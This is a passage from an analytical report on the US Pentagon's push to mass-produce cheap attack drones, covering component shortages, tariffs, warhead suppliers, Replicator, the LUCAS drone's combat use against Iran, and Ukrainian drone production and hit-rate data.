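The rules will probably spread beyond this programme. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which keeps the Blue List of drones whose supply chains the government has checked, intends to adopt the programme's framework for all but the largest classes of drone. The agency's assessors take each drone apart, and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that they have found counterfeit parts, chips wiped of their markings and Chinese ground-control equipment that had passed a line-by-line check. An American company may ship parts from a factory elsewhere, so knowing the supplier's name isn't enough. Evan Smith of Altana AI, which analysed supply chains for Gauntlet 1, argued in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Scaling What Works* that buyers have to trace each part to the plant that made it. *The White House Wants Drone Dominance* (McNabb, 2026) reports that an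 executive order of 20 July goes further, telling the Pentagon to write rules that require contractors to trace parts and software back to raw materials.

In August Trump added tariffs. Since 3 September, imported drones of up to 25 kilograms have faced a 25% duty. The duty is 100% for heavier drones, drones with thermal cameras and some components. A 25% duty on further components starts on 9 February 2027, the same month as the programme's ban on Chinese magnets and cells. The duty on products from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union is at most 15% if nearly all their critical components also come from approved countries. An American maker that switches from Chinese to South Korean motors may therefore still pay a tariff on them. Companies that build parts factories in the United States can get tariff relief, but only during construction.

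### Who makes the scarce parts

Motors are the most pressing shortage. Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire told the March hearing that ePropelled, a company in her state, was the only one in the American market making drone propulsion motors. Metz said that the company supplied several of the drone makers about to receive orders, but was not yet producing at scale. Shaheen's count is probably too low. When the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of China's lead in drone parts, West complained that it left out "dozens of U.S. companies" that had entered the business, according to War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026). But West gave no output figure, and the number of companies doesn't show how many motors they can make.

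Even American drone motors usually depend on China for their neodymium magnets. Kopyl puts China's share of these magnets worldwide at about 92%. The Pentagon's framework puts it at more than 85% for the years before 2020.

Kopyl says three Chinese manufacturers make nearly half of all lithium-ion battery cells. South Korea and Japan also have large cell makers, but these mainly supply car companies. Gonzalez and colleagues identify an American supplier, American Lithium Energy, but still rank batteries among the most constrained parts of every drone they studied.

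Electronics look less difficult. Speed controllers, which set how fast each motor turns, are circuit boards, and China made about 52% of the world's circuit boards in 2020. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together made about 30%, and the Americas just under 5%. The Naval Postgraduate School study cites these figures from BotBlox, a board maker. Allied factories could probably supply the boards for a million drones, at a higher price. American companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design the main processors, though factories in Taiwan make most of their chips. Suitable satellite-navigation receivers from outside China are harder to find.

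The study by Gonzalez and colleagues lists thermal sensors from Teledyne FLIR, an American company, so its claim that camera and sensor packages come exclusively from China and Taiwan is too broad. Still, Senator Ted Budd said at the hearing that he had met chief executives who could not buy infrared cameras in large numbers from anyone but Chinese companies.

The Pentagon has begun to finance parts production directly. West told senators that two of its offices were ready to lend to firms like ePropelled. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* reports that PDW, a drone maker in Huntsville, Alabama, won conditional backing of $820 million in August 2026 to expand component production. That is equal to about three-quarters of the Drone Dominance budget.

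### The parts for a million drones

A million four-motor drones a year would need four million motors, four million speed controllers and one million battery packs, not counting spares. That is about 333,000 motors and 83,000 battery packs a month.

There is no official public figure for American output of drone motors, so the nearest comparison is with whole drones. Gonzalez and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the largest company on the Blue List could make 4,000 drones a month. That is 48,000 drones a year, which would use 192,000 motors and 48,000 battery packs, just under 5% of what a million drones need. This capacity also doesn't show that the motors were made in America. The study lists Nidec, a Japanese company, as the motor supplier for the best-known drone made by Skydio, the largest American manufacturer.

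Capacity has grown since then. If Neros builds 100,000 drones a year at its new plant, it will need 400,000 motors, a tenth of the total. The evidence is also thin. Three of the five drone makers the Marines contacted agreed to talk, and all were wary of sharing parts lists. The team identified some of Skydio's suppliers from labels on boxes in its factory.

Gauntlet 2 is an easier test. The planned 60,000 drones would need up to 240,000 motors assembled outside the covered countries. If makers get four and a half months, as they did after Gauntlet 1, they will need about 53,000 motors a month. Building a million drones a year would take more than six times as many motors a month.

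### Warheads

An attack drone also needs a warhead, which comes from a different industry with its own safety rules. In May 2026 DIU announced a list of preferred munitions for small drones. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials chose five suppliers from 17: Bravo Ordnance, Kela Technologies, Kraken Kinetics, Mountain Horse Solutions and Northrop Grumman.

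The five companies differ widely in resources. Northrop Grumman has made munitions for decades and says it has invested more than $2 billion over several years in technology and factories to meet the programme's needs. Bravo Ordnance started in 2025 with $3.5 million in venture capital. Kela, an Israeli company founded in 2024, is mainly a software business. Terrill's report gives no production rate for any of the five.

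A place on the list brought a $10,000 prize but no order. The Pentagon refused to match drone makers with warhead suppliers, so drone makers had to find and sign up their own, according to S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official request to industry for the second phase. The Pentagon had planned to publish the list around 21 April, which it said would leave a "short but sufficient window" for finding a partner. It announced the list in May, and the qualifying round took place in June.

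Warheads also had to pass a joint weapons safety review or receive a waiver before Gauntlet 2. The review is meant to protect the soldiers who carry, store and load the weapons. A waiver gets a new warhead to them sooner, but the added risk is far greater with 100,000 warheads in depots and trucks than with ten on a test range.

Gauntlet 2 did little to show whether the warhead makers could deliver in bulk. The order for each finalist's 120 drones included only ten live warheads, for a total of 230 across 23 entries. The Pentagon can manage with fewer warheads than drones in peacetime because troops can train with reusable dummy munitions, but in a war it would need a live warhead for every drone it meant to use.

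### Whether orders will bring factories

Pentagon officials knew parts were scarce when they designed Drone Dominance, and they expect the orders to solve the problem by drawing private money into production. They call this a "stable demand signal", by which Lopez means concrete plans to buy many drones regularly over a long period. In its request to industry, the Pentagon also calls the programme an "advanced market commitment" because it publishes its quantities and prices in advance.

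The argument rests on economies of scale. Non-Chinese parts are expensive partly because factories make few of them, and factories make few because high prices deter buyers. Kopyl argues that guaranteed demand can break this cycle but bans cannot. One maker told Gonzalez and colleagues that "extreme lead times" for key components were its biggest supply problem and that it could get lower prices by buying in bulk. At an industry event that DRONELIFE (2026) covered, Metz was confident that investors would pay to expand production.

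The Pentagon's 2020 ban on drones with Chinese flight stacks, the computers and software that fly the aircraft, is a partial precedent. By June 2026 War on the Rocks counted 17 American companies making flight stacks and credited the ban for the industry's strength. But building that industry took six years, and Drone Dominance is supposed to finish in two.

At the March hearing, Senator Jack Reed asked whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or "creating demand that will outstrip supply". West and Metz had conceded in their prepared testimony that the orders might strain parts makers, and said the Pentagon would deal with shortages once it identified them.

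So far Reed's worry looks justified. By late August makers had delivered only 60% of the drones ordered after Gauntlet 1, and the stricter motor and battery rules did not apply to those drones. The target price has also risen. Metz told senators in March that the goal was a price below $2,000 by the end of the programme, but by June the target was about $3,000. The delays and higher prices are connected because the Pentagon pays a fixed price in each round. If motor prices suddenly rise, a maker can't pass on the increase, so it must either wait for cheaper motors and deliver late or lose money. The Pentagon takes on the higher cost when it sets prices for a later round.

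Roblin's more charitable reading is that the contracts were meant to cause a "supply-and-demand crunch" that would push parts makers to expand. That may well be right, but it is hard to test, since late deliveries would then count as a sign of progress. Deliveries from Gauntlet 2 will be better evidence, because if they arrive on time despite larger orders and stricter rules, parts production must have grown.

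The plan's weakest point is that the Pentagon has committed only to drone makers, so a motor factory that supplies them has no contract under the programme. The factory's main customer may lose the next contest, and the contests are due to end in autumn 2027, probably before a new factory has paid for itself. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said steady demand would have to continue "for quite a few years". The backing for PDW avoids this problem by supporting parts production directly, but it suggests that the Pentagon no longer expects orders alone to be enough.

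Civilian buyers could help keep a parts factory open. Under section 1709 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, the Federal Communications Commission has put foreign drones and critical components on its list of security risks, which keeps new models off the US market. The list covers batteries and motors, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*. American makers of crop-spraying and survey drones will therefore want the same parts as the Pentagon. That gives suppliers more customers in the long run, but for now it increases competition for scarce motors. Ukraine is also trying to move away from Chinese parts, Metz said, so it may add to that competition.

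### Stockpiles and standby factories

If the factories get built, the Pentagon will have to decide how many drones to keep in storage. Senator Mazie Hirono asked at the hearing where 300,000 of them would go and whether they would become obsolete. Metz replied that he expected them to stay in storage for months at most. He thought troops would use most of them in training, which would need hundreds of thousands a year.

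That answer deals with storage but leaves almost nothing in reserve. If training used 200,000 drones a year, the programme's 340,000 would last about 20 months. Metz estimates that Ukraine makes that many small attack drones in three weeks.

Gonzalez and colleagues recommend incentives for industry so that the Pentagon can start building a stockpile. Stockpiled drones are ready on the first day of a war, and China cannot cut off their supply. But designs go out of date quickly. Shaheen said that Ukrainians were revising their drones every two weeks. Metz said that companies could retrain some of their software nightly or weekly, but he put the cycle for the physical drones at six months. A stored drone can take new software, but its radio may need replacing if the enemy has learned to jam it. At $3,000 each, a million drones would cost $3 billion. If they stayed useful for two years, replacing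 them would cost $1.5 billion a year, more than the entire budget of Drone Dominance.

The Pentagon could instead pay for standby capacity, meaning production lines, tools and trained workers beyond what current orders need. In a crisis, the factory would build the latest design instead of one from two years earlier. But the equipment would sit idle until then, and the first new drones would still take weeks or months to reach the troops. Parts makers would need spare capacity too, because an assembly line can't build drones without motors.

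A mixture looks more sensible than either approach alone. The Pentagon could store motors, magnets and warheads, which go out of date much more slowly than radios and guidance software, and leave the final design until late. A reserve of Chinese magnets would protect against a Chinese embargo for a while, but the rules for February 2027 would keep them out of the programme's drones.

The Army already owns plants that could provide some of the spare capacity. *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025) reports that the Army's SkyFoundry project is turning depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and artillery shells into drone factories. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* reports that a year later the Army was also opening depots to drone part production. A government plant can stay open without making a profit,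 which suits it to standby work.

Regular orders for training would also keep private factories and their staff in practice, but would not necessarily leave much room for a surge. The 4,000 drones a month that Gonzalez and colleagues gave for the largest maker was already based on the longest working hours the law allows. To increase output, that company would have needed more equipment and more workers, and Drone Dominance does not pay makers to keep either in reserve.

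## Replicator, LUCAS and the larger attack drones

Drone Dominance is the Pentagon's second attempt in three years to buy cheap drones in bulk. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within two years. She wanted them to counter China, which can put far more ships and missiles around Taiwan than the United States keeps in the region. Replicator missed its target, and DAWG, the office that took over its work, later took the lead on long-range one-way attack drones such as LUCAS, which US forces first used in combat in February 2026.

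### What Replicator delivered

DIU ran Replicator differently from Drone Dominance. Officials mostly picked products that the services were already developing or buying, then used extra money and pressure from Hicks to speed them up. They wanted boats and submersibles as well as aircraft, and they kept some of their choices secret. The known choices include the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone that troops launch from a tube, and a quadcopter from PDW, the Alabama company that later won backing to make drone parts. DIU also bought software to let the systems work together. An announcement on U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's website gave August 2025 as the date for fielding the selected systems.

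The Pentagon allocated about $500 million to Replicator in fiscal year 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). That would be about $167,000 for each of 3,000 systems, more than 30 times the price of a Gauntlet 1 drone, although some of the money went to software.

The number fielded by the deadline is classified. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU from late 2023 until mid-2025, said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones to troops and had thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also gives "hundreds" and attributes the figure to one former defence official, who may well be Allen. The usual count could therefore come from one person who left before the deadline, and the number in August 2025 may have been higher. But if the Pentagon had fielded several thousand, it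 would have had good reason to announce it.

*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen considered the job done. That is a fair claim if the goal was to *procure* thousands of drones, as Maher describes it, because thousands were on contract. But Hicks had promised to field them. Hegseth was more careful in June 2025, when he testified that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding" thousands of systems. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy, contrasted his words with the shortfall. His phrase "dealing with" in October 2026 also leaves unclear whether the drones had been delivered or only ordered.

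Late funding was one reason for the shortfall. Congress did not pass the fiscal 2024 defence appropriation until March 2024, nearly seven months after Hicks set the deadline. That left about 17 months to sign contracts, expand factories and deliver. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, citing people familiar with the programme, that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. It also reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control large groups of drones from different companies.

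Replicator's supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, and that it succeeded. The claim has some merit, since DIU later ran a much faster purchase in Drone Dominance. But supporters could make that claim however few drones had arrived, and Hicks had set a target for how many would arrive and by when.

### How the work passed to DAWG

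By November 2025 the attack side of Replicator had moved from DIU to DAWG, which the Pentagon had set up within Special Operations Command. Replicator's second phase, which covered defences against small drones, had gone to a separate counter-drone task force that August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon nevertheless told The Washington Times in November that the "entire Replicator portfolio" had moved to DAWG.

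Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that engineers and military operators develop and test systems together, and that the operators write the first tactics for using them. The services then have to train the rest of the force. DAWG also took charge of a group studying the small-drone industry for Congress, so its responsibilities overlapped with Drone Dominance's.

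DIU buys through open contests, while DAWG works with a hand-picked team and does much of its business in secret. When Senator Hirono asked at the hearing about drones for the Pacific, Metz conceded that many of his drones would not suit the distances there. Marks said the Pentagon had to look at attack drones with a much longer range than its current designs, and offered to say more in a classified session.

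Larger drones also had no contest on the scale of the Gauntlets. Senator Wicker asked where the money for larger drones would come from, and West replied that his team was focusing on Group 1 but hoped to use the same contest model for heavier classes later.

In June 2026 Hegseth put DAWG under a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. His memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), covers aircraft in Groups 1 to 3, which include LUCAS, along with most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles. The manager can set common technical standards, direct changes to the services' drone budgets, decide when a design is ready for mass production and stop a system from reaching troops. The manager has no authority over the Pentagon's largest acquisition programmes or the command of forces in combat. According to Vincent's *Internal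 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West holds the post while also running Project Agincourt, and has taken leave from DIU to do so.

### How a practice target became LUCAS

LUCAS, short for Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, began as a target for air-defence practice. Engineers studied recovered Iranian drones to improve American defences, and SpektreWorks, a company in Arizona, used that work to build a target drone called the FLM-136. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment* reports that the company then revealed an armed version. The push for an American equivalent of Iran's Shahed drone began inside the Pentagon under President Biden, according to TWZ, which interviewed Michael Horowitz, one of the officials behind it. The Trump administration completed the effort. Development and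 testing took about 12 months, according to Sandboxx's *America's LUCAS kamikaze drones will get a lot scarier*.

The drone is about 10 feet (3 metres) long, with a wingspan of 8 feet (2.4 metres). Sandboxx lists a payload of 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and a reported range of about 500 miles (800 kilometres). Defense News (2026) puts its maximum take-off weight at 180 pounds (82 kilograms) and its price at around $35,000. It weighs less than half as much as a Shahed-136 and carries less than half the weight of the Shahed's usual warhead. A payload that size could wreck a radar or a parked aircraft, but not a hardened shelter.

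During development, the Pentagon paired LUCAS with satellite communications from Starlink and Viasat, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. A satellite link can let an operator retarget a drone hundreds of kilometres from the launch site, which the basic Shahed does not allow. The link also gives the enemy a signal to jam and may make the operator depend on a commercial network.

The US government owns the LUCAS design, so it can hire several factories to build the same drone. For most American weapons, the company that created the design controls it, so the Pentagon has to buy from that company or pay to develop an alternative.

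Central Command, the US military command for the Middle East, announced its first LUCAS squadron on 3 December 2025. The unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, came under the special operations headquarters in the region and reportedly had about two dozen people. Later that month, a crew launched a LUCAS from the USS Santa Barbara in the Gulf, the first launch from a ship.

### LUCAS in the war with Iran

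US forces first fired LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Central Command used it alongside Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Defense One.

Central Command would not tell DefenseScoop how many drones it had fired or had left. On 5 March Senator Jack Reed said at the drone hearing that the first days of the war had involved "hundreds of one-way attack drones". But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the LUCAS stock "in the dozens" and said, "We're not in full-rate production. So, we shipped what we had." His remarks appear in DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*.

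Reed was describing American forces operating alongside Israel, so he may have been including Israeli drones. Michael may have meant only what remained after the first strikes. But Michael was speaking specifically about LUCAS, so his figure is the better guide to how few the Pentagon had when the war began.

Evidence of their effect is weaker still. Altman (2026) reported on 5 March, in *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral*, that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had called the drones "indispensable". Cooper had access to the strike results, but he was speaking less than a week after the drones' first use and promoting a weapon that his own command had introduced. No public assessment shows what share of the drones reached their targets or what they destroyed.

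Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, called the war "clear evidence" of an era of "precise mass", meaning cheap, accurate weapons used in large numbers. The term accurately describes how both sides fought, and Iran's use of drones supports it at least as well as America's does, but this doesn't show that LUCAS hit many targets. Horowitz had pushed for the drone while in government, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

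In the first attack, cheap drones supplemented expensive Tomahawk missiles rather than replacing them, which makes the drones' effect harder to measure. A slow drone can help a missile get through by making the defenders switch on their radars or waste an interceptor, so even a LUCAS that Iran shot down may have been useful. A count of destroyed targets would miss that contribution, but crediting the drones with the whole strike would exaggerate it.

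US forces were still using one-way attack drones in July, when Central Command said it had used both flying and seagoing types. Prentis (2026), in *The American Shahed*, reported this under a headline that called it the first such attack, but LUCAS had been in combat since February. Iran says it shot down one LUCAS that month and another over the port of Bandar Abbas in October. DeCamp (2026), in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, noted that the United States had not confirmed the October loss. Iranian state television published a photograph of what it said was the wreckage. Even if both claims are true, it is hard to judge how likely the drone is to be shot down without knowing how many were launched.

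### Orders and production

On 17 March, less than three weeks after the first strikes, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to mass-produce LUCAS. The figures published since then come from different sources and measure different things.

| Quantity | Status | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of LUCAS | In stock, around March 2026 | Pentagon's chief technology officer |
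| About 6,000 LUCAS | Ordered by the Marine Corps | Press report |
| About 1,500 LUCAS a month | Planned capacity of five makers | Former senior defence official |
| Over 1,300 one-way attack drones of all types | Delivered to Central Command in 2026, by 4 November | Pentagon announcement |

TechSpot, a technology news site, reports both the order and the production capacity. It also reports that the Marine Corps wanted the 6,000 drones for the Indo-Pacific, but the war diverted them to the Middle East. Most of them cannot have arrived by early November, since Central Command had received only about 1,300 attack drones of all types that year. Five makers each producing 300 drones a month could fill the order in four months.

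Deliveries to Central Command averaged about 130 a month, roughly as many as the makers of small drones delivered every day last summer. Some larger drones may have gone to other commands, but based on the public figures, the five LUCAS factories were either running far below their planned rate or not all open yet. Deccan Herald reported that SpektreWorks held the manufacturing contracts, while TechSpot also named Integration Innovation as a builder.

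The Pentagon spent about $782 million on uncrewed and counter-drone systems for the region, according to Seapower Magazine. The 1,300 attack drones would account for about $46 million of that, or 6%, if each cost as much as a LUCAS. The rest paid for counter-drone systems and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submersibles.

Later contracts have been fairly small. In August, AEVEX Aerospace won $41 million to supply one-way attack drones to unnamed government customers (Singsit, 2026, *AEVEX wins $41m contract for one-way attack drones*). That would buy about 1,170 drones at LUCAS's price, but the contract's price per drone is not public. In July, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026) complained that large drone contracts were "not coming through" and that this was hampering companies' efforts to expand.

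In November the Pentagon gave Machina Labs, a Californian robotics company, $9 million to prove it could build LUCAS at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). Robots in shipping containers would make the drones near where troops use them. Machina must first develop and qualify a metal airframe (Singsit, 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones*). Making airframes on a Pacific island would save cargo space, but engines, electronics and warheads would still have to cross the ocean. The contract pays for a demonstration, so it adds almost nothing to the October pledge.

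How much the larger drones help meet that pledge depends on whether Hegseth was counting deliveries or orders. They would add little to deliveries. If all five makers reached their planned rate in January 2027 and kept it up, they would build 13,500 drones by 30 September. Adding the 1,300 already in the Middle East brings the total to just under 15,000, or about 7% of the 200,000 minimum.

If Gauntlet 3 goes to plan, Drone Dominance will have ordered between 182,000 and 190,000 drones by the end of fiscal year 2027. Adding the 6,000 LUCAS and the 8,000 Neros drones that the Marine Corps bought separately would bring the total to between 196,000 and 204,000. That could be enough for Hegseth to claim "hundreds of thousands" of drones ordered, but almost all of them would be small, with ranges of tens of kilometres at most. An order for 200,000 LUCAS would cost about $7 billion.

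### Which of Replicator's problems remain

LUCAS moved faster than Replicator. The Pentagon unveiled it in July 2025, used it in combat seven months later and had sent more than 1,300 attack drones of all types to the Middle East within 16 months. Replicator fielded hundreds of systems in about two years. The comparison slightly favors LUCAS because SpektreWorks started from an existing target drone, but Replicator also began with some finished products, so a head start does not explain the whole difference.

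Much of the explanation is LUCAS's simpler requirement. Replicator's managers had to take many unrelated products through production at once, each with its own maker, price and delays. LUCAS is one design for one main job, and it copies a drone that Iran and Russia had already used in large numbers. Drone Dominance also narrows the task by setting a few missions and a fixed price.

Having several makers should also help. Forecast International's *LUCAS* (2025) reports up to 20 vendors, with different companies producing airframes and warheads at the same time. If one factory fails, another can take over its share, which was impossible with Replicator's proprietary products. But every factory builds the same drone from much the same parts, so a shortage of one engine would stop them all, and an enemy who learned to defeat one LUCAS could probably defeat the rest. The Gauntlets are less exposed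 to that second risk because the winners sell different designs.

The software problem is easier for LUCAS than it was for Replicator, but it is not solved. Replicator tried to get drones from rival companies to cooperate, whereas LUCAS needs only to coordinate drones of one type. Shield AI, a Californian defence company, says its Hivemind software will act as the "AI pilot" for groups of LUCAS drones, according to DefenseScoop. That is a supplier's promise, and it does not show that the drones fired at Iran worked as a group. In March, The Washington Times (2026) still treated AI's role in combat as an open question. Most small FPV drones avoid the problem because each has its own pilot, but that makes it hard for a unit to launch hundreds at once.

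The portfolio manager's common standards could help drones from different makers work together, but could also slow purchases if companies have to redesign products that already fly well or if officials keep revising the standards.

Central Command has been as guarded about the number of LUCAS drones as the Pentagon was about Replicator's. The Congressional Research Service listed the information available to Congress as one of the main issues with Replicator. There are good reasons to hide from Iran how many drones are left, but LUCAS has no public tracker of orders and deliveries by maker, so outsiders may not learn of a shortfall until after a deadline has passed. DIU publishes such a tracker for small drones, and Drone Dominance's late deliveries came to light within months.

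Frequent reorganisation has also continued. Since the August 2025 deadline, Replicator's attack drones have moved from DIU to DAWG, then under the portfolio manager, and by October 2026 into a new task force within Special Operations Command. AutoWarCom is due to follow a year later. Each change may bring more money or authority, but companies and military units must then relearn who makes the decisions.

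The hardest step may be handing the drones over to the ordinary forces. Replicator's managers promised to do this, but in September 2025 DefenseScoop (2025) reported that questions remained about how it would happen. LUCAS went to a special operations unit of about two dozen people, which got it into combat quickly but was a poor model for firing thousands. The services will need launch crews, storage, maintenance and regular budgets. The Navy took one step in August 2026 by creating its own portfolio office for robotic systems, and it acknowledged "years of fragmented requirements" in *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (U.S. Navy, 2026).

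The Army's plans are more ambitious. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Army wants its units to fire long-range attack drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. Okinawa is roughly 600 kilometres from Taiwan, within LUCAS's reported range, but Guam is more than 2,500 kilometres away. A moving ship is also much harder to hit than a building. A propeller drone cruising at 140 kilometres an hour would need nearly six hours to fly 800 kilometres, during which a ship at 20 knots could travel more than 200 kilometres. The Army would have to track the ship throughout the flight and keep a working link to the drone, or give the drone a sensor good enough to find the ship by itself, and either would add to the $35,000 price.

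## Ukraine's war as the case for replacing costly weapons

Supporters of the Pentagon's plan base their case mostly on the war in Ukraine. West and Metz told senators that small one-way attack drones "now account for most casualties in Ukraine" and that older American weapons have become vulnerable to cheap systems. The casualty claim is probably true of drones in general, but it doesn't show what each kill cost, or whether drones could have done the same damage without artillery, mines and missiles alongside them. The Pentagon would need to know both before replacing missiles with drones.

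### Production in the millions

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre on Eastern Europe. More than 4.5 million were expected in 2025, including over 2 million FPV drones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that by July 2026 President Zelensky was claiming production of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million. In November, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, relayed an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year, which is consistent with Zelensky's total. Both figures are round, and a government at war has reasons to quote high figures.

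Procurement data give a firmer measure. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that orders from the ministry's purchasing agency were 5.5 times as high as at the same point in 2025, and deliveries almost 3.7 times as high. The headline overstates the increase, since 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%, and deliveries to one agency are not national output. In Ukraine, too, orders are growing faster than deliveries.

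Ukraine paid heavily for this growth. OSW reports record funding of 775 billion hryvnias ($18.5 billion) for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025, plus about $5 billion added in July. The first sum alone is roughly $4,100 for each of 4.5 million drones. Long-range aircraft raise that average, but it still suggests that Ukraine does not rely only on $500 quadcopters. Drone Dominance's $1.1 billion is less than 5% of the two sums combined. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit told Congress that the Pentagon planned to buy about 4,000 drones that year, while Ukraine was using more than 4,000 a day.

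The best figures for Russia cover long-range drones, because outsiders can count launches more easily than factory output. Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026) put Russian launches at about 55,000 in 2025, five times the 2024 number and about 150 a day. Литвин's *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу* (2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia plans to make 1,000 drones a day, presumably long-range ones. Ukraine has the same target and was making about 300 a day in August, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

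Supporters also point to how quickly drones can be redesigned. In 2024, Russia brought hundreds of drone operators to the front near Pokrovsk with drones on a new radio frequency, which Ukrainian jammers could not yet block. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The episode supports buying drones in small, frequent batches.

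### What the casualty figures count

The share of losses attributed to drones has risen every year, but the figures measure different things. The French Institute of International Relations estimates that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and around 80% in 2025 (cited in Euromaidan Press, 2026). Ukrainian defence officials also gave 80% for 2025, but as a share of targets struck. They counted more than 800,000 targets, including people, equipment and vehicles (Osborne, *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*).

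In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that drone units had already hit more than 800,000 verified targets that year and accounted for over 90% of all hits. *Дрони стали головною зброєю* (Шподарева, 2026) reported that he put the number of Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded over the same period at about 167,000, so most of the targets were not soldiers killed or badly wounded. *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (РБК-Україна, 2026) changed "hits" to "losses", which is a much stronger claim. By September Fedorov had left office and was putting drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

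Ukraine verifies these figures mainly by video. Forces News reports that Ukrainian drone units claimed to have hit 16,262 Russian soldiers in July 2025 and 33,019 that December, and that Syrskyi said the count included only strikes seen on drone footage. That rule excludes invented kills, but it also favours drones over other weapons, because an FPV drone films its own approach, while a shell may land in a wood with nobody watching.

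Another problem is deciding which weapon gets credit for destroying a target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that most of his team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. A database could easily credit the last weapon to arrive. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian analysts also think drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggest, because crews recover and repair many damaged guns. Watling, a RUSI researcher, based the paper on interviews and visits to Ukrainian units, mostly in the summer of 2025.

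Drones would still account for two-thirds of the total even if half of the drone hits behind the 80% figure were worthless and all hits by other weapons were real. But "drones" includes reusable bombers, which Watling ranks among Ukraine's deadliest weapons. West and Metz therefore went further than the evidence when they credited most casualties to small one-way drones.

### How often an attack succeeds

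Jajcay's records are the most detailed public account of FPV hit rates. They cover one team flying radio-controlled drones in a heavily contested part of the Donbas.

| What happened | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit, but the warhead did not explode | About 10% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3% |
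| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | About 3% |
| Everything else, such as crashes and dead batteries | The remaining 10% or so |

The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if the total includes missions that the team refused because of weather, faults or jamming. The 43% rate is better for working out cost, since a refused mission does not use up a drone, but the lower rate matters more to an infantry commander asking for help.

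About a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that stopped them taking off. If the team had scrapped every faulty one, it would have needed about three drones for each successful hit. Better factories should prevent many of these faults, and the Pentagon's inspections may catch some of the rest.

Success also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. An interview quoted in Isegoria's blog post *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* gives success rates of 70% to 80% for the best pilots and 40% to 50% for average ones. These are one person's estimates, but the range for average pilots includes Jajcay's figure.

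As a rough check from national totals, Ukraine's 800,000 targets hit in 2025, divided by 4.5 million drones made, comes to about 18 targets per 100 drones. The true hit rate for FPV drones could be well above that, because the 4.5 million includes reconnaissance aircraft and drones still in storage, or below it, because reusable bombers hit many of the targets. Still, the ratio makes 20% a reasonable figure for a first calculation, and rates of 70% look unlikely for a whole army.

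### Working out the cost per kill

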